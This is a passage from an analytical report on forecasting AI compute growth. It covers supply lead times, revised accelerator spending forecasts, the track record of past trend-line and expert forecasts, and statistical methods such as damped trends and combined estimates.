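| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI concludes that lead times grow by about a year for every tenfold increase in scale. When it applied this to OpenAI, the company had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2x a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this to around 2035.

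Less than two tenfold increases in compute can produce a five-year delay if every step along the way takes longer than the last. Suppose that compute has been growing 2.2x a year, and that each tenfold increase adds a year to the time a 2.2x step takes. A step is about a third of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so each new one takes about four months longer than the one before. The next step takes 16 months and the fifth takes 32. Together the five take ten years instead of five, and growth has fallen to about 1.3x a year by the end. The result depends heavily on the assumption that a tenfold increase adds a year. Epoch AI thinks it could add as little as four months, which would make the delay less than two years.

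So far, the largest buyers haven't waited for returns. Patel says that a big part of Google's spending in 2026 went on deposits for turbines it will need in 2028 and 2029 and on data centres for 2027. Ordering the items that take longest years ahead lets a company work on several steps at once. Anthropic has disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s IPO Puts AI Demand In Focus*. It expects to incur about half of that cost before the end of 2030.

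Smaller buyers were under more pressure by late 2026. The yield on CoreWeave's bonds had risen to almost 18%, according to Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*. The cost of insuring Oracle's and Alphabet's debt against default had also reached a record. A company that has to pay 18% to borrow will struggle to finance chips that lose value within a few years, even if it has customers for them.

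### SemiAnalysis cuts its forecast

On 13 November 2026, SemiAnalysis lowered its forecast of spending on AI accelerators, 11 days after the previous version. *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook* (456X Semi-AI, 2026) and *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026) together give the new figures.

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
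| Spending on accelerators ($ billion) | 392 | 627 | 758 | 796 | 923 |
| Change from previous forecast | About 0 | −19% | −28% | −41% | −40% |
| Growth over the year before | – | 60% | 21% | 5% | 16% |

SemiAnalysis gave most weight to revenue and financing. Leading AI developers added revenue more slowly in the third quarter of 2026, so it lowered its forecast of their compute purchases to what their revenue could plausibly cover. Lenders and shareholders had also become warier, especially of projects without a contract from a large cloud company. SemiAnalysis gave less weight to the midterm elections, although it expected them to delay 5.8 GW of American data centres due between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

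Daniel Newman, who runs the research firm Futurum, doubted that these reasons justified such a large cut. He asked whether demand had really collapsed in the ten days since SemiAnalysis identified more than 9 GW of capacity for SpaceX's expansion in 2027. He considers plans for 2027 and most of 2028 largely settled. He also understood SemiAnalysis to have lowered its assumed price for one future Nvidia chip from $191,000 to $118,000.

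Lower prices account for most of the cut in forecast spending in the later years. SemiAnalysis reduced its 2030 forecast by 40% for spending but only 15% for the area of AI silicon. Its forecast of power demand fell by about a third, and 456X Semi-AI attributes 60% of the 2030 reduction to chips that draw less electricity than SemiAnalysis had assumed. SemiAnalysis still expects silicon area to grow 80% in 2028 and 57% in 2029, while Dean expected chip area to grow only 25% a year after 2027. If chips also improve at Dean's rate of 1.35x a year, the computing power added annually would grow about 2.4x in 2028 and 2.1x in 2029.

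For that to happen, the price per unit of silicon area would have to fall by about a third every year. SemiAnalysis expects cheaper memory and thinner profit margins at Nvidia to lower prices this much, and it cut its forecast of Nvidia's computing revenue in 2030 by 66%. If Nvidia and the memory makers held that price steady instead, the same budgets would buy only 21% more silicon in 2028 and 5% more in 2029. Additions would then grow about 1.6x in 2028 and 1.4x in 2029.

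## How have earlier trend lines and expert forecasts of AI compute fared?

Forecasters have predicted a slowdown in AI compute growth since at least 2018. The first warnings, about a trend of tenfold growth every year, were right. Most of the cautious forecasts made since 2022 have been too low. Hardly anyone forecast the world's stock of AI chips before 2025, so the record mostly covers training compute and spending.

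### OpenAI's tenfold trend

In May 2018, OpenAI published "AI and Compute", an analysis of how much computation researchers had used to train well-known AI systems. It runs from AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, to AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017 that took about 300,000 times as much computation. The fitted line doubles every 3.4 months, or 11.5x a year, which OpenAI described as roughly tenfold annual growth.

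OpenAI argued that the trend might last because startups were designing chips specifically for AI and researchers kept finding ways to use more chips at once. There was also room to spend more, since the largest training runs used hardware that cost only a few million dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. OpenAI concluded that it would be wrong to be confident the trend would end soon, but that past trends could not show how long it would last. Greg Brockman, then its chief technology officer, was more confident and told a US House committee that he expected the trend to continue for five more years.

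Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calculated what the trend line implied for later models. The line reached 20,000 petaFLOPS-days by the time OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, but GPT-3 used about 3,600. (A petaFLOPS-day is about 8.6×10^19 operations.) The table extends the line at the same rate from 20,000 petaFLOPS-days in 2020. The last column starts instead from the compute GPT-3 used and applies the two growth rates that Epoch AI finds in data from before GPT-3, 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x a year for the largest.

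| Model | Release | OpenAI's line (operations) | Estimated actual | Overshoot | At 3.2x to 6.9x a year from GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 1.7×10^24 | 3×10^23 | 5.5-fold | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.6×10^27 | 2×10^25 | 80-fold | 8×10^24 to 7×10^25 |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 10^28 | 5×10^25 | 190-fold | 2×10^25 to 3×10^26 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5×10^29 | 5×10^26 | About 1,000-fold | 10^26 to 6×10^27 |

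From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the largest known run grew about 4.3x a year, a little below the 5x that Epoch AI measures for frontier language models since 2020. A mid-2020 extrapolation that allowed for uncertainty would therefore have included the actual 2025 figure, but the top of its range would have been 50 times the bottom. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* also shows that growth of 4x or 5x a year from GPT-3 fits GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra well. That is a weaker test, because the data used to estimate the rate include those models.

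Some of the confusion about when the trend broke comes from AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017. Extending Lohn and Musser's line back to that month gives about 35 petaFLOPS-days, but AlphaGo Zero took about 1,900, more than 50 times as much. GPT-3 took twice as much computation as AlphaGo Zero, yet that was less than a fifth of what the line gives for GPT-3's date.

Lohn and Musser wrote that the trend had continued more or less uninterrupted up to GPT-3, while *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* (2021) said it had ended around the time of OpenAI's post. That note measured growth from one compute record to the next and found less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten in the three years before.

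Growth in computing power at the frontier slowed around 2018, to about 4.2x a year. This holds even without AlphaGo Zero and a related program, which Epoch AI leaves out because DeepMind used most of their computation to simulate games. One possible reason for the slowdown is that early experiments used little of the computing power already available, so researchers could scale them up quickly until about 10^22 operations, beyond which developers had to build large dedicated clusters. Epoch AI isn't confident in this explanation, but it resembles the current argument about AI's share of wafer capacity.

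### The warnings about money

Within two months of OpenAI's post, Carey (2018) calculated in *Interpreting AI compute trends* how long anyone could afford to continue the trend. He estimated that AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million. The compute used in the largest experiments was growing tenfold every year, but computation was getting ten times cheaper only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

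If a technology company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, private developers would reach their limit in 3.5 to 4.5 years. The US government could keep up the trend for five or six years by spending 1% of GDP, as it had on the Manhattan Project. Specialized hardware that made computation another thousand times cheaper would add three or four years. Carey concluded that the trend could last 3.5 to 10 years at most, and stressed that it might end sooner.

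The trend ended much sooner. The 2021 note put the cost of GPT-3 at $5 million to $12 million, about what Carey thought AlphaGo Zero had cost and less than a thousandth of his spending limit for private companies. Carey was right to rule out Brockman's five more years of growth for private companies, but a spending limit only sets the latest date at which growth can stop, and developers stopped following the trend while they still had plenty of money.

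Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, drew on OpenAI's data to argue more generally that anyone who learns that an input has been growing faster than they thought should also conclude that this growth is less sustainable than they thought.

In 2022, Lohn and Musser calculated that if the price of computation stayed constant, the trend line implied a model costing over $450 million at the end of 2021 and more than annual US GDP by June 2026. If computation per dollar doubled every two years, the cost would still pass GDP by May 2027. They also estimated that by the end of 2025 a single model would need every AI accelerator in every data centre for three years. That estimate assumed 35 million new accelerators a year, which they acknowledged was probably too high. (Epoch AI counts about 20 million in total by late 2025.) But the trend was so steep that a tenfold error in the number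 of chips would have changed the date by only a year.

Lohn and Musser were less accurate about what would replace the trend. They expected compute to keep growing, but thought progress would depend far more on efficiency than on massive increases in compute. They were particularly worried about coordinating thousands of chips, and reported that some experts doubted developers could spread models like GPT-3 across many more.

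As an illustration, they described a future GPT-4 that would need at least 450,000 petaFLOPS-days. OpenAI released the real GPT-4 fourteen months after they published. Epoch AI estimates that it took about half the compute they described, or 65 times as much as GPT-3.

### Cotra and the superforecasters

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", written at the funder Open Philanthropy, is probably the best-known forecast from this period. It used comparisons, such as with the human brain, to estimate how much computation developers would need to train an AI system that transforms the economy. It then estimated when they could afford that much computation, which required assumptions about compute.

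Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that a dollar would buy 4×10^17 operations. Together these imply a run of 4×10^26 operations, close to Grok 4's 5×10^26. To get there from GPT-3, training compute had to grow 4.2x a year.

The match is partly luck, because Cotra's original estimate seems to have made two offsetting errors, assuming too much spending and too little computation per dollar. In 2022, she raised her assumption to 3.8×10^18 operations per dollar because newer chips were two to three times better, large companies paid two to three times less than the public price, and developers were using a larger fraction of each chip's speed. At that rate, Grok 4's training would have cost only about $130 million. By then, she also thought a billion-dollar run by 2025 was less likely than before. However, the largest known run is not a complete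 test of her forecast, because she had always expected the developer of the most expensive run to keep it private.

She assumed that after 2025, spending would double every two years and the price of computation would halve every two and a half years. Training compute would then grow 1.9x a year, less than half the recent rate. This can't be tested against public figures yet, because the largest known training run dates from July 2025.

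Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) also judges that Cotra's assumptions about spending and prices were close. It attributes the lateness of her median forecast, 2050, mostly to her underestimating algorithmic progress. She expected better methods to make training about 30% more efficient each year, compared with a later estimate of 200%. Readers could easily mistake the late date for evidence that she underestimated the growth of computing power.

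The Forecasting Research Institute asked similar questions in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Of the 169 participants, 80 were superforecasters, people with unusually good records on short-term questions. Participants submitted their last forecasts at the end of October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. About 30 superforecasters answered each compute question.

The superforecasters' median forecast for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, with a range of $10 million to $70 million. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that by 2023, Epoch AI's estimates already put the cost of the largest run above that median. The superforecasters also underestimated how much computation a dollar would buy in 2024, and the true figure was outside their 90% interval. Part of that error arose because the question asked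 about a chip's retail price, and large buyers pay less.

Their longer forecasts were even more cautious. The medians for 2024 and 2050 imply that spending on the largest training run would double every 8.4 years, reaching about $300 million in 2050. Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* finds that this cost had been growing 2.4x a year since 2016.

According to Hadshar's summary, many participants multiplied the current cost by a modest factor. They argued that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years, that technology companies were cutting budgets, and that a shortage of text would keep language models small. Growth of 2.4x a year from the same $10 million would have given about $70 million by the end of 2024, the top of their range.

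The other participants, experts on AI and on other catastrophic risks, gave compute forecasts that were generally closer to Cotra's by about a factor of ten. Despite this advantage on compute, the experts did about as well as the superforecasters on the 38 tournament questions with known answers by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

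### Market analysts

In August 2025, the research firm Omdia forecast that sales of AI chips for data centres would rise from $123 billion in 2024 to $207 billion in 2025 and $286 billion in 2030. The market would grow by two thirds in 2025, then by less than 7% a year through 2030. Omdia thought smaller, specialised models and more efficient software were already reducing demand for computing.

SemiAnalysis's estimate of spending on AI accelerators in 2026, $392 billion, is 37% above Omdia's forecast for 2030. The two firms may define the market differently, but probably not by enough to explain the gap, because Omdia's total for 2024 exceeds Nvidia's computing revenue that year by about $20 billion, a plausible amount for all other suppliers.

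Nvidia's sales alone may have overtaken Omdia's 2030 forecast for all chip designers. In 2024 the company took about 83% of the market as Omdia defines it, and it accounts for more than 60% of the computing power in Epoch AI's data. A share of 60% to 83% would give it $235 billion to $325 billion of the accelerator spending in 2026. The high end exceeds Omdia's 2030 forecast, and the low end is four fifths of it.

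Stock analysts' 2025 forecasts also seem to have been too low. The consensus was that Nvidia's total sales would reach about $250 billion by 2027, with GPUs making up roughly $230 billion. On the estimate above, Nvidia has reached that in 2026. The size of the error depends on whether analysts meant calendar 2027 or Nvidia's fiscal 2027, which ends in January 2027 and falls almost entirely in 2026. If they meant the fiscal year, the consensus could have been nearly right or about 30% too low.

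Analysts have been raising their forecasts as results come in. S&P Global's *AI infrastructure results in 2025 top expectations, forecast upgraded* (2026) reports revenue of $337 billion in 2025 for a broader market that includes storage, networking and software. S&P Global raised its forecast of total revenue through 2030 by 25%, partly because suppliers had repeatedly beaten the financial guidance behind its previous forecast. It still expects growth to slow soon, averaging only 28% a year to 2030.

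### Inferring chip output from a share price

A forum post from 2025 tried to get a forecast of chip production from Nvidia's market value. In principle, a company's value is the sum of its future cash flows, discounted because investors prefer money sooner. The author worked backwards to find how fast Nvidia's cash flow had to grow to justify its share price, then converted the sales into chips:

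World GPU production = Nvidia's GPU sales ÷ (price per GPU × Nvidia's market share)

The estimate for 2027 uses the analysts' consensus. Sales of $230 billion, a price of $18,000 per GPU and a market share of 80% imply production of 16 million GPUs, about a quarter of the figure in Dean's AI 2027 forecast. The share price was consistent with production of 15 million to 250 million GPUs a year in 2030, and 30 million to 30 billion a year in 2035.

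The range is wide because investors care about profit, and Nvidia could earn the same profit from very different numbers of chips. If it keeps its near-monopoly, it can justify its share price by selling fairly few chips at high margins. If competitors catch up and chips become a commodity, the market would have to be vastly larger for Nvidia to earn as much.

In the forecast, the price of a GPU stays constant or falls by up to 30% a year, which alone can change the number of chips by a factor of 35 over ten years. Nvidia's assumed market share in 2035 ranges from 20% to 90%, which adds a factor of 4.5. Together, these two assumptions account for a factor of about 160 in the thousandfold range, and profit margins and growth rates account for the rest.

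A share price also averages over possible futures. If investors think AI will probably disappoint but see a small chance that Nvidia becomes enormously profitable, that chance could account for most of the company's value. The number of chips implied by the share price would then match neither future. The author concluded that stock valuations are a poor way to predict concrete outcomes.

The estimate for 2027 shows how much the price assumption matters. Its prices are based on how fast a given chip model gets cheaper, so its GPUs are best read as H100-equivalents (H100e). If additions keep growing 2.5x a year, chip designers will sell about 35 million H100e in 2026, already 2.2 times the estimate for 2027.

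Higher revenue explains a factor of 1.4, since buyers are spending $392 billion instead of the $288 billion implied for the whole market in 2027. The remaining factor of 1.6 comes from lower prices, since an H100e costs about $11,000 on these figures instead of $18,000. Even a perfect revenue forecast would have missed most of the growth in computing power. Similarly, SemiAnalysis's November 2026 revision cut its forecast of spending much more than its forecast of silicon area.

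### A panel that expected fast progress

Forecasters who expect AI to advance quickly can also be too cautious about revenue. Epoch AI, working with the AI Futures Project and the forecasting site AI Digest, examined 421 people's answers to a survey about AI in 2025. Half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. The survey had no question on the amount of compute, but it covered the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which helps pay for chips.

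The median forecast for annualised revenue at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Roughly half the error, on a logarithmic scale, came from the outdated starting point of $4.7 billion given in the survey, when OpenAI and Anthropic alone were already at about $6.4 billion. The other half came from underestimating growth. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4x from the survey's figure, but revenue grew about 4.8x.

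Although the same people forecast too low on some questions, they were almost exactly right about scores on two difficult tests of AI systems, one in mathematics and one in machine learning research. They overestimated scores on a well-known programming test, and only about a third as many Americans as they expected named technology as the country's main problem.

### Overshoots and undershoots

| Forecast | Made | Predicted | Outcome |
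|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's trend line | 2018 | 1.6×10^27 operations by March 2023 | 2×10^25 |
| Cotra's spending and price assumptions | 2020 | 4×10^26 operations in 2025 | 5×10^26 |
| Epoch AI's trend for notable models | 2022 | About 4x a year | 4.4x a year to May 2024 |
| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | $35 million for the largest run by the end of 2024 | Higher by 2023 |
| AI Digest survey | Around the start of 2025 | $16 billion in revenue | $30.4 billion |
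| Nvidia consensus | 2025 | $230 billion in GPU sales by 2027 | $235–325 billion in 2026 (implied) |
| Omdia | August 2025 | $286 billion in 2030 | $392 billion in 2026 |

These cases fit the idea that steep trends from short windows overshoot and cautious judgement undershoots, but they are weak evidence for it. Only one of them is a steep trend that failed. The undershoots are not independent, because the same spending boom made the forecasts of the superforecasters, the analysts and the survey respondents too low. Caution had done well before the boom. Carey and Garfinkel were right to doubt OpenAI's trend, since extrapolating it would have given an answer wrong by a factor of 80 within five years.

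Forecasts that fail badly also get more attention than those that turn out roughly right. "AI and Compute" is a standard example of a failed forecast, and Omdia's stands out because the market passed it in little more than a year. Epoch AI's 2022 estimate of 4x a year has been roughly right, although the 90% interval for growth since then (1.5x to 11.8x) is so wide that many other estimates would fit it too. Dean's forecast for AI 2027 was also close, at only about 10% too low on the stock at the end of 2025.

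The superforecasters expected little change partly because they extrapolated from a few years in which training costs had been flat. Someone who extended the trend from 2018 to 2021 would have expected the largest training run to at most double by 2024, and GPT-4 far exceeded that. Epoch AI's estimate of 4x growth a year came from data going back to 2010, which included both the rapid growth before 2018 and the lull after it.

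## How do forecasters weigh judgement against trend data?

The packaging and memory estimates in AI 2027 include two large judgements that almost cancel, so the final growth rate is close to the suppliers' own forecast. Dean raised the suppliers' guidance of 1.6x a year to 2x because both kinds of production had reportedly grown 2.5x in 2024, and he expected suppliers to keep beating their guidance. He then divided by 1.2 because he expected manufacturing to get harder as packaging moved towards stacked dies and memory stacks grew from 8 layers to 12 and then 16. That gives 1.67x, which he rounded to 1.65x.

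The table shows what each judgement does to the stock at the end of 2027, with Dean's other figures unchanged.

| Adjustment to suppliers' plans | Growth in chip area a year | Stock at end of 2027 (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6x | 93 |
| Increase only | 2x | 160 |
| Cut only | 1.33x | 61 |
| Both | 1.65x | 100 |

The increase alone would have added 67 million H100e and the cut alone would have removed 32 million, but together they add only 7 million. Someone comparing the 1.65x with the suppliers' 1.6x could easily conclude that Dean had just followed company guidance.

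The forecaster's two judgements cancel out in his central estimate, but their uncertainties combine. If each could be wrong by about 10%, and the errors were independent, his annual growth rate could be wrong by about 14%. After three years, his estimate of the area of chips produced could be wrong by about 50%.

Each judgement has a weak point. The increase from the planned 1.6x to 2x relies on a single year's growth, the 2.5x of 2024. On a logarithmic scale, 2x is halfway between the two growth rates, so Dean in effect gave them equal weight, though he doesn't say he chose the number that way. He gives reasons for the cut but no data. Dividing by 1.2 three years in a row means that a packaging line of a given nominal size makes 42% fewer chips in 2027 than in 2024. TSMC and SK Hynix also knew roughly what they would be making when they published their guidance, so the 1.6x may already have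 allowed for some of the difficulty.

So far, the increase looks better than the cut, since the area of AI chips produced seems to have about doubled in 2025. Dean was right to doubt the 1.6x plan, but TSMC later projected just over 1.8x a year for packaging, so 2x may have been slightly high.

### What happens when planners adjust a forecast

Most of the evidence on such adjustments comes from ordinary companies, where a computer forecasts each product's sales and planners then change some of the numbers. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) covers more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies. The planners' changes improved accuracy on average at three of the companies. Large adjustments tended to help most, while small ones often made forecasts worse. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and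 more often went in the wrong direction, which suggests that planners were too optimistic.

In an earlier version of the study, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006) followed three manufacturers that forecast monthly and a retailer that forecast weekly. The planners met to discuss promotions, prices, stocks and the weather, then agreed a final forecast for the next period. They adjusted about 12,000 of the 66,000 forecasts. The table compares the percentage errors of the computer's forecasts with those of the adjusted ones.

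| Adjustment | Mean error before | Mean error after | Median error before | Median error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 29% | 40% | 20% | 18% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 47% | 27% | 21% | 16% |
| Retailer, upward | 32% | 65% | 21% | 43% |
| Retailer, downward | 41% | 29% | 25% | 21% |

At the manufacturers, upward adjustments reduced the median error but increased the mean, because a few adjustments were far too large. About a third of the manufacturers' upward adjustments went in the wrong direction, as did half of the retailer's. The retailer's planners sometimes confused forecasting sales with deciding how much stock to hold. They would have forecast more accurately by assuming that next week's sales would equal this week's.

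The 2006 paper also used data from later periods to test ways of improving the adjustments. One was to halve every adjustment, which is the same as averaging the planner's forecast with the computer's. At the manufacturers, this cut the mean error of upward-adjusted forecasts from 43% to 38%. But it raised that of downward-adjusted forecasts from 30% to 49%, because planners had good reasons for those adjustments and were already making them too small. Preventing the smallest half of adjustments didn't help overall, even though small adjustments were the most likely to go in the wrong direction. The best method was to estimate from past data how much weight each company's adjustments deserved. This cut the mean error of the retailer's upward-adjusted forecasts from 48% to 27%.

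By this record, Dean's cut should have been more reliable than his increase, but the opposite seems to have happened in 2025. One year is weak evidence, but the reason may be that the biases differ. Planners who forecast their own company's sales tend to expect too much from the next promotion. Chip manufacturers, by contrast, lose money on idle factories, so their capacity plans are probably too low, and an outsider who raises them is correcting that bias.

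The companies could also estimate a correction from thousands of past adjustments, each with an outcome known a week or a month later. Nobody has a comparable record for AI chips, where a forecaster makes one or two adjustments and waits years for the result. It still helps to publish the unadjusted number and the reason for each change, as Dean did. The planners' software had a place to record reasons, but they used it so inconsistently that they could not explain their old adjustments to the researchers.

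### Damped trends

Forecasters can also build caution into the trend itself. A damped trend assumes that growth will continue but weaken by a constant fraction each period. If *b* is the latest growth in the logarithm of additions, the forecast for *m* years ahead is:

log additions = latest log additions + *b* × (φ + φ² + … + φ^*m*)

If φ is 1, growth continues at the same rate, and if it is 0, additions stay at their current level. For values in between, growth slows each year and additions approach a ceiling.

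Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, tested whether damping the trend improves forecasts, using 1,001 series of business, economic and population data. They fitted each model to the early part of a series and compared its forecasts with the rest. The mean error was 16.2% when the model could damp the trend and 18.1% when the trend had to continue in a straight line. The advantage was small one period ahead (8.3% against 8.7%) and larger eighteen periods ahead (21.7% against 24.8%).

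But the gain came mostly from erratic series. Gardner and McKenzie also looked at a subset of 111 series, in which most of the yearly series had a strong trend. The fitted model damped only about a fifth of those, and was no more accurate on yearly series than a straight line. They called a rival method that damped every trend "overly conservative", since its forecasts ran well below the data when growth was strong. Gardner later viewed damping every trend more favourably, writing in his review *Exponential smoothing* that it was still difficult to beat because researchers had made little progress in choosing the right method for each series.

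Damping also did well in the much larger M4 competition, in which teams forecast 100,000 series. *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition* (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2019) puts it first among five principles for economic forecasting. One of the paper's simple benchmarks halves the average trend. Halving a 2.5x trend on a logarithmic scale gives 1.58x a year. If annual additions grow at that rate from 14 million H100e in 2025, the stock rises from 20 million to 42 million at the end of 2026 and 77 million a year later. The 42 million already looks too low, since the stock had reached roughly 32 million by mid-2026.

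A forecaster could estimate the damping factor φ from the data instead of halving the trend, but a few years of data on AI chips are not enough for a reliable estimate. In Epoch AI's figures, the growth of additions fell from 4.1x in 2024 to 2.7x in 2025, which gives φ = ln 2.7 / ln 4.1 = 0.70. For Nvidia and Google alone, it fell from 3.1x to 2.9x, which gives φ = 0.94. Damping the 2.7x growth of 2025 by these two values gives a stock of 94 million or 142 million H100e at the end of 2027. If the lower figure is right, Dean's forecast is slightly too high. A steady 2.5x a year would produce the higher figure.

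The contest is also an imperfect guide to this series because the organisers removed the names and dates from the data, which, as Castle and colleagues point out, ruled out using any knowledge of the subject. The results therefore show how to extrapolate a series without knowing what it measures, but not whether someone who has studied TSMC's packaging plans would do better. M4 also contained few series as short as this one. Its shortest yearly series had 13 observations and its shortest quarterly one had 16, the same number of quarters that Epoch AI's chip data covered by the end of 2025.

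### Intuitions about exponential growth

Psychologists have found that people who extrapolate exponential growth by intuition usually guess much too low, the opposite of the bias that damping corrects. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, give the series 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, which reaches 22,026 after five more steps. They report an earlier experiment in which most people extrapolated as if the growth exponent were about a fifth of its true value when they saw numbers, and a twenty-fifth when they saw a graph. Someone using a fifth of the exponent would expect this series to reach only about 400.

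Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, argues that the earlier experiment, from 1975, had a flawed design and that researchers kept citing it during the coronavirus pandemic without noticing. There is other evidence for the bias, though. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants looked back at five days of rising case numbers in March 2020 and underestimated the growth by 46% on average. Their guesses formed an almost straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two.

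*Intuition and exponential growth* reports an experiment in which participants were told that cases were rising 26% a day. Their median forecast was 15,000, but the correct answer was about a million. AI chip additions have grown by about 26% a quarter, or 2.5x a year. People underestimate such growth by less over a short horizon. Someone who expected additions to keep rising by the same absolute amount each quarter would forecast that they triple in two years, whereas at 2.5x a year they would grow a little over sixfold.

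Forecasters of AI compute use spreadsheets, which remove arithmetic errors, but intuition can still affect what they do with the result. A forecaster who finds 142 million H100e implausible may look for reasons to reduce it, without asking how much of that doubt comes from a poor feel for compounding. Mathematical training may not be enough protection. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, the protocol for a review of this research, notes that the bias also occurs among people with an advanced education in mathematics. Cordes, Foltice and Langer, in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, found that participants strongly overestimated the accuracy of their intuitive judgements. They distinguish misunderstandings of exponential growth from arithmetic errors, and a calculator can fix only the latter.

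Presenting the growth differently seems to help. When participants in the experiment with 26% daily growth instead heard that cases doubled every three days, their median forecast rose from 15,000 to 256,000, though that was still only a quarter of the right answer. Timmers and Wagenaar found that people also did much better with series that shrink. For AI chips, a forecaster could ask how long the industry takes to sell another 20 million H100e, the total it had sold by the end of 2025. If sales grow 2.5x a year, that takes about seven months at the average pace of 2026 and less than three months at the average pace of 2027.

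### Combining two estimates

A forecaster who has both a trend and a supply-side estimate doesn't have to choose between them. A standard method is to average them and give more weight to the less uncertain one. Since growth compounds, the averaging uses the logarithms of the growth factors. If the trend has standard deviation σ₁, the supply-side estimate has σ₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the average with the smallest variance gives the trend a weight of:

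*w* = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

The supply-side estimate gets the remaining weight, 1 − *w*. The variance of the combined estimate is:

σ² = σ₁²σ₂²(1 − ρ²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

For example, suppose the trend is for additions to grow 2.5x a year with a standard deviation of 0.25 in logs, or roughly a two-thirds chance of growth between 1.9x and 3.2x. Suppose a supply-side model gives 2.2x with a standard deviation of 0.15, or a two-thirds chance of 1.9x to 2.6x. The 2.2x is close to the growth in Dean's production table, excluding the part that depends on the scenario's events in 2027.

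If the errors are independent, the trend gets a weight of 0.0225 / (0.0625 + 0.0225), or 26%, and the supply-side estimate gets 74%. The combined growth factor is 2.28x.

The errors probably aren't independent, though. Dean took his figure for chip efficiency from Epoch AI's historical trend, and a collapse in AI investment would make both estimates too high. With a correlation of 0.5, the trend's weight falls to 8% and the result to 2.22x, because the trend is the less certain estimate and much of its information is already in the other one. Above a correlation of 0.6, the formula gives the trend a negative weight and the result drops below both estimates. A forecaster who gets a negative weight should probably recheck the assumed correlation before trusting the result.

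The next table extends the example to the stock at the end of 2027. It starts from a stock of 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, with 14 million added that year, and applies the same growth factor in 2026 and 2027.

| Estimate | Growth of additions | Standard deviation | Stock (million H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend alone | 2.5x | 0.25 | 142 | 82–272 |
| Supply-side alone | 2.2x | 0.15 | 119 | 85–170 |
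| Combined, independent errors | 2.28x | 0.13 | 124 | 93–170 |
| Combined, correlation of 0.5 | 2.22x | 0.15 | 120 | 87–173 |

Dean's 100 million is inside every range. The combined estimates give an 11% chance that the stock ends up below 100 million if the errors are independent, and an 18% chance if they have a correlation of 0.5. The ranges don't include errors in the starting figures. If Epoch AI's numbers for 2025 were 10% too high, every stock figure in the table would also be 10% too high.

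These percentages are less objective than they look, because the standard deviations are judgements. Epoch AI's published interval for its 3.3x trend implies a standard deviation of about 0.13, but this measures how well the line fits past quarters and doesn't allow for a change in growth. A forecaster who used 0.13 for the 2.5x trend would give it 58% of the weight and get 2.37x. A forecaster who chooses 0.25 is therefore already judging how likely a slowdown or another surge is.

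The standard deviation of 0.15 for the supply-side estimate may be too small. Dean forecast that additions would grow 2.2x in 2025, but they grew 2.7x, an error of about 0.2 in logs. Using 0.2 as the standard deviation, and assuming independent errors, raises the trend's weight from 26% to 39% and the combined growth estimate to 2.31x.

Forecasters who don't trust their standard deviations can use equal weights, which here give 2.35x and a stock of 130 million. Combining forecasts has a good record. *The M4 Competition* reports that 12 of the 17 most accurate methods in that forecasting contest were combinations. The weights make only a modest difference here because the two estimates are close. Putting all the weight on one or the other gives a stock of 119 million or 142 million, while the 90% range on the estimate that assumes independent errors is 77 million wide.

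### Trends or limits

Some forecasters would keep the trend until a limit is clearly slowing growth. They can argue that the trend already reflects every bottleneck suppliers have overcome since 2022. Someone building a supply-side model can list the shortages they see much more easily than the workarounds companies will find once prices rise. Epoch AI's 2024 forecast of American power for AI, for example, soon looked far too low. Damping the trend also didn't improve forecasts for strongly trending yearly series, which gives this view some support.

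It is hard to tell when a limit has started to slow growth, because additions swing so much from quarter to quarter. If AI chips could not take any more wafers from other products, additions would grow only about 1.55x a year (1.15x from new capacity times 1.35x from better chips). A forecaster who still assumed 2.5x growth would overestimate additions by about 60% in the first year and by a factor of 2.6 in the second.

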